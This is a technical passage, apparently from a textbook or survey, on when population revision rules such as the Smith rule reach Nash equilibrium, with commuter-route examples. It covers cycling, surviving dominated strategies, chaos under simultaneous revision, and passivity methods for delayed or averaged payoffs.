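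The original game would also slow down the Smith rule. If no strategy starts with a share above 2/n, no switch can gain more than 2/n. This limit holds from then on, because the most crowded strategy has the lowest payoff and nobody switches to it. With a thousand strategies, no switch rate exceeds 0.002, so a population that starts far from uniform evens out slowly.

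## Cases in which the population does not settle

The theorems on potential and contractive games rely on strong assumptions about payoffs. The case for Nash equilibrium would be stronger if some revision rule led to it in every game, but impossibility theorems show that broad classes of rules cannot do this.

### No rule works in every game

In an unpublished paper of 1996, Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels constructed a family of four-strategy games that defeats a whole class of rules at once. Arrange the strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a circle. An agent loses 1 on meeting a user of the opposite strategy, gains a small amount ε on meeting a user of the strategy one place behind, and otherwise gets nothing:

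F₁ = εx₄ − x₃, F₂ = εx₁ − x₄, F₃ = εx₂ − x₁, F₄ = εx₃ − x₂

If ε is zero, this is a potential game with f(x) = −(x₁x₃ + x₂x₄). The potential is highest when no two opposite strategies are both in use, so the population moves to one strategy or two neighbouring ones, and every such state is an equilibrium. A small positive ε removes these equilibria. When everyone uses strategy 1, strategy 2 has a payoff ε higher. Once most agents have moved to strategy 2, strategy 3 has a higher payoff, and so on round the circle. The only equilibrium left is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), but the incentive to concentrate on neighbouring strategies is still much stronger than ε, so from most starting states the population keeps cycling far from it.

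Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) state in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that if a dynamic satisfies a version of positive correlation and depends continuously on the game, then for some range of ε there is a whole region of starting states from which it never approaches the equilibrium. This result covers every pairwise comparison rule.

Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that for any game with linear payoffs and a unique equilibrium, one can construct a dynamic with positive correlation that reaches the equilibrium from every starting point. This is consistent with the theorem, because the designer has to know the game and the same dynamic will fail in another one.

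Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, drop the assumption that agents move towards higher payoffs and restrict only their information. In an uncoupled dynamic, each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy and the player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. No uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

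One example of non-convergence has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability one half.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. In the new equilibrium player 1 must choose the first action with probability 0.52, say, because only this keeps player 3 indifferent. Players 2 and 3 still randomise equally.
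2. A convergent dynamic must rest at the new equilibrium, so player 1 must stay at 0.52 when the others are at one half.
3. Player 1's adjustment can't depend on player 3's payoffs. Player 1 must therefore also stay at 0.52 in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is 0.5.
4. The same holds for each player and for every probability close to one half, so no player directly corrects their own deviation. Mathematically, the growth rates of small deviations (the eigenvalues of the linearised system) then add up to zero. Convergence would need all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible.

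The theorem assumes a smooth differential equation in which small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially. It does not rule out uncoupled dynamics that converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, or dynamics that stay near Nash equilibrium most of the time but leave it infinitely often. Other uncoupled dynamics lead to correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept in which players' choices may depend on shared signals.

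It also has little bearing on a single population like the commuters, because they all have the same payoff function, and a driver who knew their own would know everyone's. The Smith rule also isn't smooth, since its switch rate has a kink where the payoff gain is zero. The result of Hofbauer and Swinkels is the one that applies to the rules in question here.

A 2023 theorem shows that in one game with three strategies per player, no dynamic converges in the strictest of several senses. The theorem assumes nothing about incentives or information. The game is degenerate, a special case that a small change in payoffs would destroy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), which describes the theorem, uses complexity theory to look for similar results in ordinary games and for weaker kinds of convergence.

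These theorems do not show that failure is common. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies whether simple dynamics find equilibria in which nobody randomises, in games with finitely many players. No simple dynamic finds such an equilibrium in every game that has one, but with enough players, some simple dynamic succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of those games. We cannot infer from this result how often the Smith rule would succeed.

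### Bad rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors gives a simpler example of a population that never settles. In the "bad" version, a loss costs more than a win gains. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the payoffs to the strategy in each row against the strategy in each column are:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

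The only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where every strategy has an expected payoff of −1/3.

Suppose the population is slightly away from equilibrium, at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The payoffs to rock, paper and scissors are then −0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. Under the Smith rule, scissors players switch to rock and paper, and some rock players switch to paper, so the shares change at rates of 0.02, 0.13 and −0.15. As paper grows, scissors becomes more attractive. Growth in scissors later makes rock more attractive, and the population starts to circle.

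The function Ψ, used to prove convergence in contractive games, also explains why the circle widens. Switching still lowers Ψ, here at a rate of 0.0097, but the changes in payoffs now raise it at a rate of 0.0199, half the sum of the squared growth rates, so Ψ rises overall. Ψ always rises close to equilibrium, because the payoff part shrinks with the square of the distance and the switching part with its cube. Hofbauer and Sandholm use this comparison to prove that the equilibrium repels the population whenever the win is smaller than the loss.

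The population's state stays within the triangle of possible states, which contains no other rest point. In two dimensions, a path that stays within bounds and away from rest points must approach a closed loop, called a limit cycle. With the payoffs in the table, a numerical solution of the Smith dynamic gives a loop that takes about 2.5 units of time to complete, during which each strategy's share varies between about 0.17 and 0.51.

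Agents on the loop earn slightly more than they would at equilibrium, averaging about −0.31 instead of −0.33. This is because ties, which pay 0, more than the average match, are more common when the shares are unequal. Hofbauer and Sigmund offer a related intuition for the instability: the population earns less at equilibrium than along the cycle of best replies from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

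### A dominated strategy that survives

A strategy is strictly dominated by another if its payoff is lower at every state. Game theorists usually discard such strategies first. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the Smith rule does not always eliminate them, even though it moves agents to better strategies. They extend an argument that Ulrich Berger and Hofbauer made for BNN in 2006.

Bad rock-paper-scissors can be extended with a fourth strategy, a twin of scissors with identical payoffs. In equilibrium, rock and paper each have a share of one third, while scissors and twin can divide the remaining third in any way. This line of equilibria still repels the population, which keeps circling.

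Meanwhile, the shares of scissors and twin become equal. Agents who pick candidates from a list consider the two equally often, whatever their shares, so both gain the same number of newcomers from rock and paper. Users of both also leave at the same percentage rate, so the more popular one loses more agents. With x_S and x_T for the two shares,

d(x_S − x_T)/dt = −(x_S − x_T) × (total rate at which a scissors player switches away)

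During part of every lap, scissors players have a better strategy to switch to, and the gap between the shares of scissors and twin narrows a little further. In the long run, the population circles around the state (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) with equal shares of scissors and twin. A loop around this state passes on both sides of it, so twin's share exceeds one sixth at some point on every lap.

Lowering the payoff to twin by a small amount d at every state makes scissors strictly dominate it. But every switch rate depends continuously on payoffs, so if d is small enough, the population moves almost exactly as before. Such a small change can shift an attracting loop slightly but can't make it disappear or stop attracting. Twin's share therefore still exceeds one sixth infinitely often, from all starting states except those in a thin tube around the old line of equilibria. Hofbauer and Sandholm can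 raise the one sixth to any number below one half by starting from a less symmetric version of rock-paper-scissors.

This can happen even if no agent switches to a worse strategy. At the state (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), the payoffs are −1 for rock, −0.2 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. If d is 0.31, the payoff for twin is −0.11, so rock players gain 0.89 by switching to twin and paper players gain 0.09. Twin gains users at a rate of 0.23 and loses them to scissors at a rate of only 0.03. The players who switch to twin would have gained more by switching to scissors, but an agent who considers one candidate at a time doesn't know this.

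The general theorem in the same paper covers every dynamic that meets four conditions:

- Continuity: growth rates are Lipschitz continuous in the payoffs and the state.
- Positive correlation.
- Nash stationarity.
- Innovation: if the state is not an equilibrium and an unused strategy has the highest payoff, that strategy's share starts to grow.

For any such dynamic, there is a game in which the share of a strictly dominated strategy stays above some positive level from most starting states. The guarantee of one sixth no longer holds, because a rule that meets the conditions may be biased against the dominated strategy.

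Hofbauer and Sandholm use the "hypnodisk" game for this proof because some dynamics settle at the equilibrium of bad rock-paper-scissors. Hypnodisk also has three strategies, but its payoffs are nonlinear. Near the centre, more popular strategies have higher payoffs, which drives the population outwards. The population is driven back from the edges because less popular strategies have higher payoffs there. In the ring between, the payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other, and there is no equilibrium. Positive correlation is enough to trap the population in this ring.

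All pairwise comparison rules satisfy the four conditions. Best response and standard imitation do not, and both eliminate dominated strategies. Best response violates continuity, while standard imitation violates Nash stationarity and innovation. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of twin to scissors falls at the constant percentage rate d, so twin dies out however small its disadvantage. But this result is fragile. Hofbauer and Sandholm find that a slightly inferior twin survives under a mix of nine parts imitation and one part Smith rule, in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.1.

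### How large the disadvantage can be

The continuity argument does not determine how small d must be, so Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles numerically with payoffs of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. The table gives the largest d at which the twin's share keeps returning to a given level.

| Level that twin keeps reaching | Smith rule | Comparison with the average (BNN) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
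| 5 per cent | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1 per cent | 0.66 | 0.22 |

These are large disadvantages in a game where a win is worth only 1. The Smith rule allows larger ones because agents compare the candidate strategy's payoff with their own. In the example above, a rock player with a payoff of −1 sees a gain of 0.89 in twin. If the player compared twin with the average payoff of −0.31 instead, the gain would be only 0.20.

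Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that sensible people do not use a strategy they know to be dominated, but they doubt that agents in large, complicated games would always know. Under the Smith rule, a twin user who considers scissors sees an advantage of d and switches at a correspondingly low rate. The agent cannot learn from the rule that this advantage is permanent. Real players of a four-strategy game would surely work it out, so the finding has more force where there are many strategies and their payoffs fluctuate.

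Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace the survival to an advantage that such dynamics give to rare strategies. Suppose that twin had a share of 0.001 in the example, and scissors 0.199. The payoffs would be the same, and twin would still attract about 0.23 of the population per unit of time, or 232 times its share. Scissors, the better strategy, would gain more agents in total but grow by only 2.4 times its share. As twin becomes rare, this advantage can offset its lower payoff.

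Standard imitation has no such bias, because agents meet users of a strategy in proportion to its share. Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard this neutrality as a legacy of the replicator dynamic's origin in biology, and they describe plausible kinds of imitation that lack it. For example, an agent might meet several others, list the strategies they use and pick one from the list at random. A strategy with one user in the group is then as likely to be picked as one with three, which favours rare strategies and allows dominated ones to survive under imitation too. Dominated strategies can also survive if agents tend to follow the majority, which favours common strategies.

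When agents switch only to better strategies, though, dominated strategies survive only if payoffs keep changing. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this survival a disequilibrium phenomenon. If the population converges, payoffs settle and the limit is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent uses a dominated strategy. Pairwise comparison therefore eliminates dominated strategies in potential games, and in contractive games when the rules are impartial.

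This defence fails for rules under which agents copy others without comparing payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Viossat consider two strategies with constant payoffs, where agents copy at a rate proportional to the other agent's payoff and make a second attempt if the first agent they meet uses the same strategy as they do. If the worse strategy's payoff is two thirds of the better one's, its share of the population settles at 20 per cent.

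### When everyone revises at once

If many agents revise together instead of one at a time, even a potential game with a single equilibrium can fail to settle.

Suppose the town closes route 3, leaving route 1 at 10 + 20x₁ minutes and route 2 at 15 + 10x₂. The equilibrium is still an even split. Each morning, all drivers look at the latest travel times and switch, at the same moment, with probability h for every minute they would save. If the share on route 1 is 0.5 + y with y positive, route 1 is slower by 30y minutes, and each of its drivers leaves with probability 30hy. The new deviation is

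y − (0.5 + y) × 30hy = y(1 − 15h − 30hy)

If y is negative, the same happens with the routes swapped. For a small deviation, the last term is negligible, so each step multiplies the deviation by about 1 − 15h.

- If h is below 1/15, the deviation shrinks without changing sign.
- If h is between 1/15 and 2/15, it changes sign at each step but still shrinks.
- If h is above 2/15, it changes sign and grows.

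With the commuters' h of 0.01, the factor is 0.85, so they would reach equilibrium even if they all revised together. If h is 0.1, a share of 0.51 on route 1 becomes 0.495 and then 0.503. If h is 0.15, the same share becomes 0.487, then 0.517, 0.478 and 0.530, and the swings keep growing.

The neglected term adds to the overshoot, so large deviations are more destabilising than this approximation suggests. With h equal to 0.1, a starting share of 0.7 on route 1 leads to successive shares of 0.28, 0.76, 0.18 and 0.97. Route 1 is then so slow that the formula gives a switching probability above one. If we cap it at one, every driver on route 1 leaves. From then on, all the drivers alternate between the two routes, with trips of 25 and 30 minutes instead of the 20 at equilibrium.

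A deviation grows in this way if it exceeds 1/(15h) − 1/2. This threshold falls from 1/2, the largest possible deviation, at h = 1/15 to zero at h = 2/15. Drivers whose response rate h is between these values therefore settle after a small disturbance but not after a large one.

Every driver in these examples switches only to the road that is faster at the time, but drivers who switch before seeing what the others do might as well be acting on outdated information, since the effect is much the same. Giving each driver an independent alarm clock that determines when they can switch removes the problem, because they no longer all switch at once.

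### Chaos with two strategies

Simultaneous revision can also produce chaos, which is less predictable than alternation between two roads. Bielawski and colleagues prove that this can happen in two-strategy anti-coordination games, even ones as simple as the two-route game. In these games, each strategy has the higher payoff when few agents use it. They are all potential games, so in continuous time every pairwise comparison rule leads to equilibrium.

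For each such game, they construct a revision protocol and a step length for which the equilibrium repels nearby states and the population's movement is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means that paths from any two starting states in some uncountable set come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often. That set may be so small that nobody would observe the chaos, so it matters that the equilibrium also repels nearby states.

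By the theorem, some protocol behaves this way, and it can be either imitative or sign-preserving. The sign-preserving protocol is a pairwise comparison protocol in the broad sense, but an odd one. In an example where the equilibrium share of strategy A is 0.2, all of A's users leave at once when its share is 0.25, but only a quarter leave when its share is 0.4, even though A's disadvantage is then four times as large. Bielawski and colleagues concede that such a rule may be artificial.

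Imitative protocols can produce chaos without such a contrived construction. If the equilibrium is an even split, every imitative protocol that treats the two strategies symmetrically becomes chaotic when the steps are long enough. This includes pairwise proportional imitation, so the result applies to imitating drivers in the two-route game. If the equilibrium is not an even split, Bielawski and colleagues obtain chaos by making agents respond more strongly to payoff gains in one direction than in the other.

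They leave open whether the Smith rule can produce chaos in discrete time, and suspect that it would take a more complex game. The formula for the deviation rules out chaos in the two-route game. Every deviation shrinks when h is below 1/15. When h is above 1/15, the deviation changes sign at each step, and increasing its size never reduces the size of the next one. Because probabilities are also capped, the swings can only die out, repeat at a constant size or grow until the whole town changes roads each morning. Drivers who imitate others behave less regularly. A large overshoot leaves few people on the faster road to copy, so the return can take many steps, and the number of steps depends on exactly how few people are left there.

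## Payoffs that lag or anticipate

Random alarm clocks stop drivers from all switching at once, but each driver may still act on outdated information. Suppose route 3 is still closed and drivers rely on an app that shows travel times averaged over recent days. When drivers reach the even split, the app may still show route 1 as slower because it was crowded last week. Drivers then keep leaving route 1 and overshoot the equilibrium.

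Payoffs can also depend on the past because of delays or prices that adjust slowly, as Kara and Martins mention. For example, a manufacturer might take months to raise its price after its parts become popular. Agents may also process payoffs before acting on them. Mabrok (2018), in *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations*, distinguishes taking past payoffs into account from responding to their current trend, which amounts to a simple forecast.

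### The feedback loop

The theorems on potential and contractive games assume that payoffs depend only on the current state. More generally, a payoff mechanism turns the history of population states into current payoffs. The population responds by moving to a new state, which then affects later payoffs. The mechanism's memory is a list of extra variables, q:

dq/dt = G(x, q), p = H(x, q)

A population game is the special case without q. Park, Shamma and Martins (2018), in *Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, consider smoothed payoffs, which follow the true ones at a rate λ:

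dpᵢ/dt = λ(Fᵢ(x) − pᵢ)

The information in these payoffs is 1/λ units of time old on average. In the two-road town, let y be the share on route 1 minus one half, and let g be the number of minutes by which the app shows route 1 as slower. The true difference is 30y. With the commuters' switch rate of 0.01 per minute saved, small deviations follow

dy/dt ≈ −0.005g, dg/dt = λ(30y − g)

If the information is ten days old on average, the town swings back and forth with a period of about 56 days, and each overshoot is about a quarter as large as the one before. With up-to-date information, it would not overshoot at all. A fixed delay is more destabilising than an average. If the app showed the exact travel times from some number of days earlier, small swings would grow whenever that delay exceeded about 10.5 days.

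In all these cases, the app shows the true travel times once traffic stops changing. The game that gives the payoffs in this limit is called the stationary game, and its Nash equilibria are the states the population should reach. Here the stationary game is the original two-road game, so the equilibrium is still an even split, and memory affects only whether the population reaches it.

The potential alone is no longer enough to settle that question. When drivers leave the even split because of old reports, the potential falls, even though every driver who switches moves to the road with the higher reported payoff.

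### Delta-passivity

Control engineers analyse feedback loops by tracking energy, or a quantity that behaves like it. A resistor or capacitor is passive, meaning it never releases more energy than it started with plus what it has since received. If all the components in a loop are passive and at least one keeps using up energy, the loop settles.

Delta-passivity applies this idea to revision rules. The energy flowing into the population is the sum Σᵢ (dpᵢ/dt)(dxᵢ/dt), which is positive when payoffs rise for growing strategies relative to shrinking ones. A rule is delta-passive if there is a function S(x, p), never negative, such that between any two times t₀ and t₁

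S(t₁) − S(t₀) ≤ ∫ Σᵢ (dpᵢ/dt)(dxᵢ/dt) dt

S is called a storage function. The left side of the inequality is the increase in stored energy, and the right side is the energy received. "Delta" refers to the use of changes in payoffs and shares instead of their levels. The inequality must hold however the payoffs vary, even in ways that no game would produce.

For impartial pairwise comparison rules, the Lyapunov function Ψ from the theorem on contractive games is a storage function. To see why, treat the payoffs as a free input and differentiate Ψ with respect to the payoff of one strategy k:

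∂Ψ/∂pₖ = Σᵢ xᵢφₖ(pₖ − pᵢ) − xₖ Σⱼ φⱼ(pⱼ − pₖ)

The first sum is the inflow to strategy k and the second term is the outflow, so the derivative equals Vₖ, the growth rate of k's share. Changes in payoffs therefore raise Ψ at the rate Σₖ Vₖ(dpₖ/dt), which is the energy received. Switching can only lower Ψ, because impartiality ensures that agents who switch have less left to gain. Park and colleagues credit this result to Fox and Shamma, who applied passivity methods to contractive games in 2013.

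Guaranteeing convergence requires a limit on the energy the payoff mechanism can supply. A contractive game supplies none, because the energy flow is zero or negative whenever the population moves. A mechanism with memory may supply some, as long as the total is limited by what it has stored.

Smoothed travel times in the original three-route game meet this requirement. Write rᵢ for dpᵢ/dt, the speed at which the reported payoff to route i is changing. The slopes of the three travel times are 20, 10 and 5 minutes, and the mechanism's stored energy is

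W = (r₁²/20 + r₂²/10 + r₃²/5) / (2λ)

Differentiating the smoothing equation shows that W supplies all the energy given to the drivers and loses a further r₁²/20 + r₂²/10 + r₃²/5 per unit of time. The total Ψ + W therefore falls until the reports stop changing and nobody switches. Under any impartial pairwise comparison rule, the town reaches equilibrium however old the averaged information is, though it may oscillate many times first.

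An engineer can thus check the population and the mechanism separately, and one who replaces the app needs to check only the new app. *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games* (Arcak and Martins, 2020) develops this approach for several populations. Kara and Martins prove a theorem of this kind that also covers some rules under which users of different strategies revise at different rates.

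### Why the replicator rule does not qualify

Park and colleagues prove that the replicator dynamic is not delta-passive. When payoffs are fixed, no energy flows in, so the stored energy of a delta-passive rule cannot rise. The replicator dynamic violates this condition.

Because the inequality must hold for all changes in payoffs, the derivative of S with respect to each payoff must again equal that strategy's growth rate. For the replicator dynamic, this makes S equal to half the variance of payoffs across agents, plus some function of the shares alone. Suppose one driver in a thousand is on route 1, the rest are on route 3, and the trips are fixed at 10 and 35 minutes. Half the variance is then 0.3, and it rises to 78 as drivers copy one another and route 1 reaches half the traffic. The added function can't offset such rises in general, because if all payoff differences were ten times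 as large, half the variance would grow a thousand times as fast, but the added function would change only ten times as fast.

Under the Smith rule, Ψ falls from 312 to 156 between the same two states. Direct choice is fastest at the start, when most drivers can still gain by switching, whereas imitation speeds up as more drivers take the better route.

The replicator dynamic is passive in another sense. Mabrok measures the energy flow by Σᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ − x\*ᵢ), using the population's distance from an equilibrium x\* instead of its speed. The stored energy is −Σᵢ x\*ᵢ ln(xᵢ/x\*ᵢ), and its rate of change equals the energy flow exactly, so the dynamic loses no energy. The feedback loop between population and game settles if the game uses up energy, but the population can circle forever if the game only returns it, as in rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses.

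This other kind of passivity also limits regret. Abdelraouf and colleagues show that regret stays finite if a similar inequality holds with any fixed strategy in place of x\*. In a replicator population that starts with equal shares of three strategies, no strategy's cumulative payoff ever exceeds the population's cumulative average payoff by more than ln 3, or about 1.1 units of payoff multiplied by time.

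### Counterclockwise dissipativity

A modeller who doesn't know whether drivers imitate needs a condition that works for both kinds of rule. Martins and colleagues found one by starting from positive correlation, which imitation and pairwise comparison share. They call a payoff mechanism counterclockwise dissipative if the integral

∫ Σᵢ xᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) dt

stays above some fixed number over every time span and for every path the population might take.

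The name refers to a graph with a strategy's share on the horizontal axis and its payoff on the vertical axis. If the share and the payoff repeat a cycle, the integral over one cycle is the area inside the curve, counted as positive if the curve runs counterclockwise and negative if clockwise. With several strategies, the areas are added. A mechanism that could produce a negative total would fail the condition, because repeating the cycle would decrease the integral without limit.

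In economic terms, the condition limits how much agents can gain by switching. The average payoff Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ changes at the rate Σᵢ xᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) + Σᵢ pᵢ(dxᵢ/dt), and the second sum is the correlation sum. Payoffs are bounded, so if the integral of the first sum cannot fall without limit, the integral of the correlation sum cannot rise without limit.

Martins and colleagues prove that a memoryless game meets the condition exactly when it is a potential game. In a potential game, the accumulated correlation sum equals the rise in the potential, which for the commuters is 8.25 minutes from their starting state to equilibrium under any rule. In a game without a potential, the gains along some closed path add up to a positive amount, so a population that kept following that path would accumulate unlimited gains. In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, a population that moved from all rock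 to all paper, all scissors and back to all rock would gain 3 on every lap.

Their second theorem covers mechanisms with memory. If such a mechanism is counterclockwise dissipative, every well-behaved rule leads the population to the Nash equilibria of the stationary game.

1. Positive correlation means that the correlation sum is never negative.
2. The payoff mechanism limits its total over all time.
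3. The sum changes gradually, so it must tend to zero. Otherwise it would keep returning to some positive level and staying near it long enough for the total to grow without limit.
4. By Nash stationarity, the correlation sum is zero only when every strategy in use has the highest current payoff.
5. Once the population slows down, payoffs approach those of the stationary game, so the limits are its equilibria.

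No step uses impartiality, so the theorem covers all pairwise comparison rules and their hybrids with imitation, though not pure imitation.

Martins and colleagues test the theorem with three strategies whose stationary payoffs are 1 − xᵢ. Strategy 1 also receives a bonus that starts at 2 and decays exponentially, while strategies 2 and 3 temporarily lose payoff while their shares grow. From four starting states, the Smith rule, comparison with the average, and a mixture of 100 parts imitation to one part Smith rule all lead to equal shares.

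### Averages, forecasts and delays

Smoothed travel times fail the counterclockwise condition. Route 1's reported payoff is still high as the route fills and still low as it empties, so the curve runs clockwise. The same smoothing satisfies the condition in a coordination game, where a strategy's payoff rises with its share. The lag keeps the reported payoff low while the share grows and high while it shrinks, so the curve runs counterclockwise.

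Hankins and colleagues study first-order payoff modifications, which add one simple layer of memory to a game. These include averaging, anticipation and an approximation to a fixed delay. A formula that covers all three is

p = F(x) + k(F(x) − q), dq/dt = λ(F(x) − q)

where q is the smoothed payoff.

- If k = −1, agents see only the smoothed payoff.
- If k is positive, they add a correction for the recent trend, which works as a forecast.
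- If k = −2 and λ = 2/τ, the formula is the first-order Padé approximation to a delay of τ, which replaces the exact delay with a ratio of two linear expressions.

Hankins and colleagues prove convergence under sign conditions on the mechanism, for rules that are delta-passive. For the formula above, the two energy accounts fit together in one line. Eliminating q and multiplying by the growth rates gives

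Σ(dpᵢ/dt)(dxᵢ/dt) + λ Σpᵢ(dxᵢ/dt) = (1 + k) Σ(dFᵢ/dt)(dxᵢ/dt) + λ ΣFᵢ(dxᵢ/dt)

Delta-passivity limits how far the total of the first sum on the left can fall. The second sum on the left is λ times the correlation sum. If F is a potential game, the last sum on the right is the rise of the potential, so its total is also limited. If the remaining term is never positive, the accumulated correlation sum is bounded and the population reaches equilibrium.

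The sign of that term depends on k and on the game. It vanishes with pure averaging, so a population following an impartial pairwise comparison rule reaches equilibrium in every potential game, whether agents prefer strategies that few or many others use. With forecasts, or with a mixture of current and averaged payoffs, the game must also be contractive. With the approximate delay, 1 + k is negative, which reverses the requirement, so the argument works for 123 Coordination but not for traffic.

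Some restriction on delays in traffic is unavoidable. In the two-road town, the approximation predicts growing swings for delays above 13.3 days, but the true limit is 10.5 days. An engineer who relied on the approximation would wrongly approve a delay of 12 days.

### A Lyapunov function that does not depend on the rule

The theorem of Martins and colleagues guarantees that the population eventually reaches equilibrium, but not that a population starting close to equilibrium stays close on the way. A Lyapunov function would provide this guarantee. Jeng and Martins construct one from the payoff mechanism alone. They start from a storage function S(x, q) for the mechanism that satisfies

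dS/dt ≤ Σᵢ xᵢ(dpᵢ/dt) − D

The left side is how fast the mechanism's stored energy grows. The sum on the right is the energy flow, which equals the rate at which the average payoff would change if payoffs changed but nobody switched strategy. D is how fast the mechanism uses up energy, and it is never negative.

The Lyapunov function is L = S − Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ + C, where the constant C makes its lowest value zero. Subtracting the average payoff cancels the energy flow and leaves minus the correlation sum, ρ:

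dL/dt ≤ −D − ρ

Neither term on the right can increase L. The first depends only on the mechanism, while the second depends on the revision rule. No well-behaved rule makes ρ negative, so the same L works for all of them. For stability, L must also be zero exactly at the equilibria, and D may be zero only when the memory has caught up and payoffs match those of the stationary game.

For a potential game without memory, L is the gap between the highest potential and the current one. Jeng and Martins extend this to agents who compare current payoffs with those at a smoothed population state q:

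dq/dt = λ(x − q), p = F(x) + k(F(x) − F(q))

When traffic changes slowly, these payoffs approximate the ones that will prevail k/λ units of time later. If F has a strictly concave potential f and k is positive, the Lyapunov function is

L = f_max − f(x) + kB(x, q)

Here B is the Bregman divergence, which is the height at x of the plane tangent to f at q, minus f(x). It is zero only when x and q coincide. Since L never rises and B is never negative, if a population's smoothed state starts out accurate, its potential never falls below its initial value.

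One example is a road network with three routes from A to D: ABD, ACD and ABCD. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of traffic on these routes, the travel times are 5 + 6(x₁ + x₃), 4 + 16x₂² and 4 + 6x₁ + 10x₃. At the only equilibrium, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), each trip takes 8. A congestion-growth toll charges drivers when a route's travel time is above its value at smoothed traffic levels, in proportion to the difference, and pays them a bonus when it is below. Unlike a marginal-cost toll, which charges drivers for the delay they cause others, it disappears once traffic settles and leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

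In the simulation, k and λ are both 1 and everyone starts on ACD. The payoffs to the three routes are −5, −20 and −4. Without the toll, the Smith rule brings the town to equilibrium within a fraction of a time unit. With the toll, drivers who leave ACD quickly raise the cost of the other two routes, while those who stay receive a bonus. If the smoothed traffic did not change, the three routes would cost the same, about 7.6, once 22 per cent of drivers had left. The rest leave gradually as q catches up. L starts at about 3.54 and falls steadily to zero.

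The example demonstrates the theorem but is a weak argument for the toll. When 22 per cent have left ACD, the average trip still takes about 12 units of time, compared with 8 at equilibrium. The untolled population reaches equilibrium sooner. A toll on growth would be more useful where drivers tend to overshoot, which they don't do here.

The method also works for some potentials with several peaks, as long as the smoothed part of the payoff comes from a strictly concave function. Every solution then approaches the set of equilibria, but only equilibria at local peaks are stable.

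### Comparing the two conditions

The delta-passivity approach places stronger demands on the rule, while the counterclockwise approach places its main demand on the payoff mechanism.

| | Delta-passivity | Counterclockwise dissipativity |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule needs | its own storage function, as impartial pairwise comparison has | Nash stationarity and positive correlation |
| Hybrids that include imitation | not known to qualify | qualify |
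| Memoryless games covered | contractive games | potential games |
| Smoothed payoffs in congestion games | covered | not covered |
| Smoothed payoffs in coordination games | not covered | covered |
| Forecasts in congestion games | covered | covered |

Linear payoffs F(x) = Ax satisfy the counterclockwise condition if the matrix A is symmetric, while delta-passivity requires the game to be contractive. Good rock-paper-scissors meets only the contractive condition, and 123 Coordination meets only the symmetry condition. Martins and colleagues print the contractive condition with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.

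Neither approach covers commuters who mostly imitate and rely on averaged travel times. The averaging rules out the counterclockwise approach, and Martins and colleagues conjecture that no hybrid with a replicator component is delta-passive. This may be only a gap in the theory, because near the even split of the two-road town such a hybrid behaves like a slower Smith rule and the swings die out.

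Averaged payoffs in rock-paper-scissors also fall outside both approaches, and there the population does fail to settle. When wins and losses are equal, the Smith rule leads to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) if payoffs are up to date, but nearby states move away from that equilibrium at every value of λ if payoffs are averaged. When λ is 1, a small deviation grows about 38-fold in each cycle of 7.3 time units, because agents keep switching to the strategy that did well a little earlier. In good rock-paper-scissors, where a win adds 3 and a loss subtracts 2, the equilibrium remains stable only if λ exceeds 37.5, which means the information must be less than 0.027 time units old on average.

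A noisier rule can tolerate more lag. Park and colleagues define strict output delta-passivity, under which the population also uses up energy in proportion to the square of its speed, and find that rules with this property, which include the logit rule, are stable in a larger class of games. When wins and losses are equal and λ is 1, the equilibrium is stable under the logit rule if the noise parameter η is above about 0.29.

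Park and colleagues prove that, with three or more strategies, no strictly output delta-passive rule can satisfy both Nash stationarity and positive correlation. The logit rule still rests at the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors because the game is symmetric, but in the three-route town drivers keep switching to route 3 because of the rule's noise.

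## Running the rule without a coordinator

Agents who act on late or smoothed payoffs still receive a figure for every strategy. The theorems about lag take this supply of figures for granted, although engineers like pairwise comparison largely because it seems to need no central control. Kara and Martins write that its agents operate "in a fully decentralized manner". By this they mean that an agent:

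- needs the payoff values, but not the mechanism that generates them
- needs no information about what other agents are doing
- doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, including about when to revise

A driver can follow the Smith rule without a model of the roads, a traffic count or a timetable. Kara and Martins add that this answers a familiar criticism of Nash equilibrium, that players could reach it only if they knew one another's strategies. Their answer holds wherever a theorem guarantees convergence.

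The claim that the rule runs without a coordinator is about how agents make decisions, and it doesn't specify who controls the payoffs. Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, point out that a population game may be a pricing scheme run by a coordinator or may arise from the way agents affect one another. The claim also doesn't explain why all the agents follow the same rule. For commuters, the shared rule is a hypothesis about behaviour. If designers instead program the rule into artificial agents, a possibility Jeng and Martins mention, then the designers have chosen it for all of them.

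Even choosing the scale of the switch rates requires some knowledge of the game. A driver who doesn't know the largest possible savings could pick a scale that makes the switching probabilities add up to more than one.

### Where the payoff figures come from

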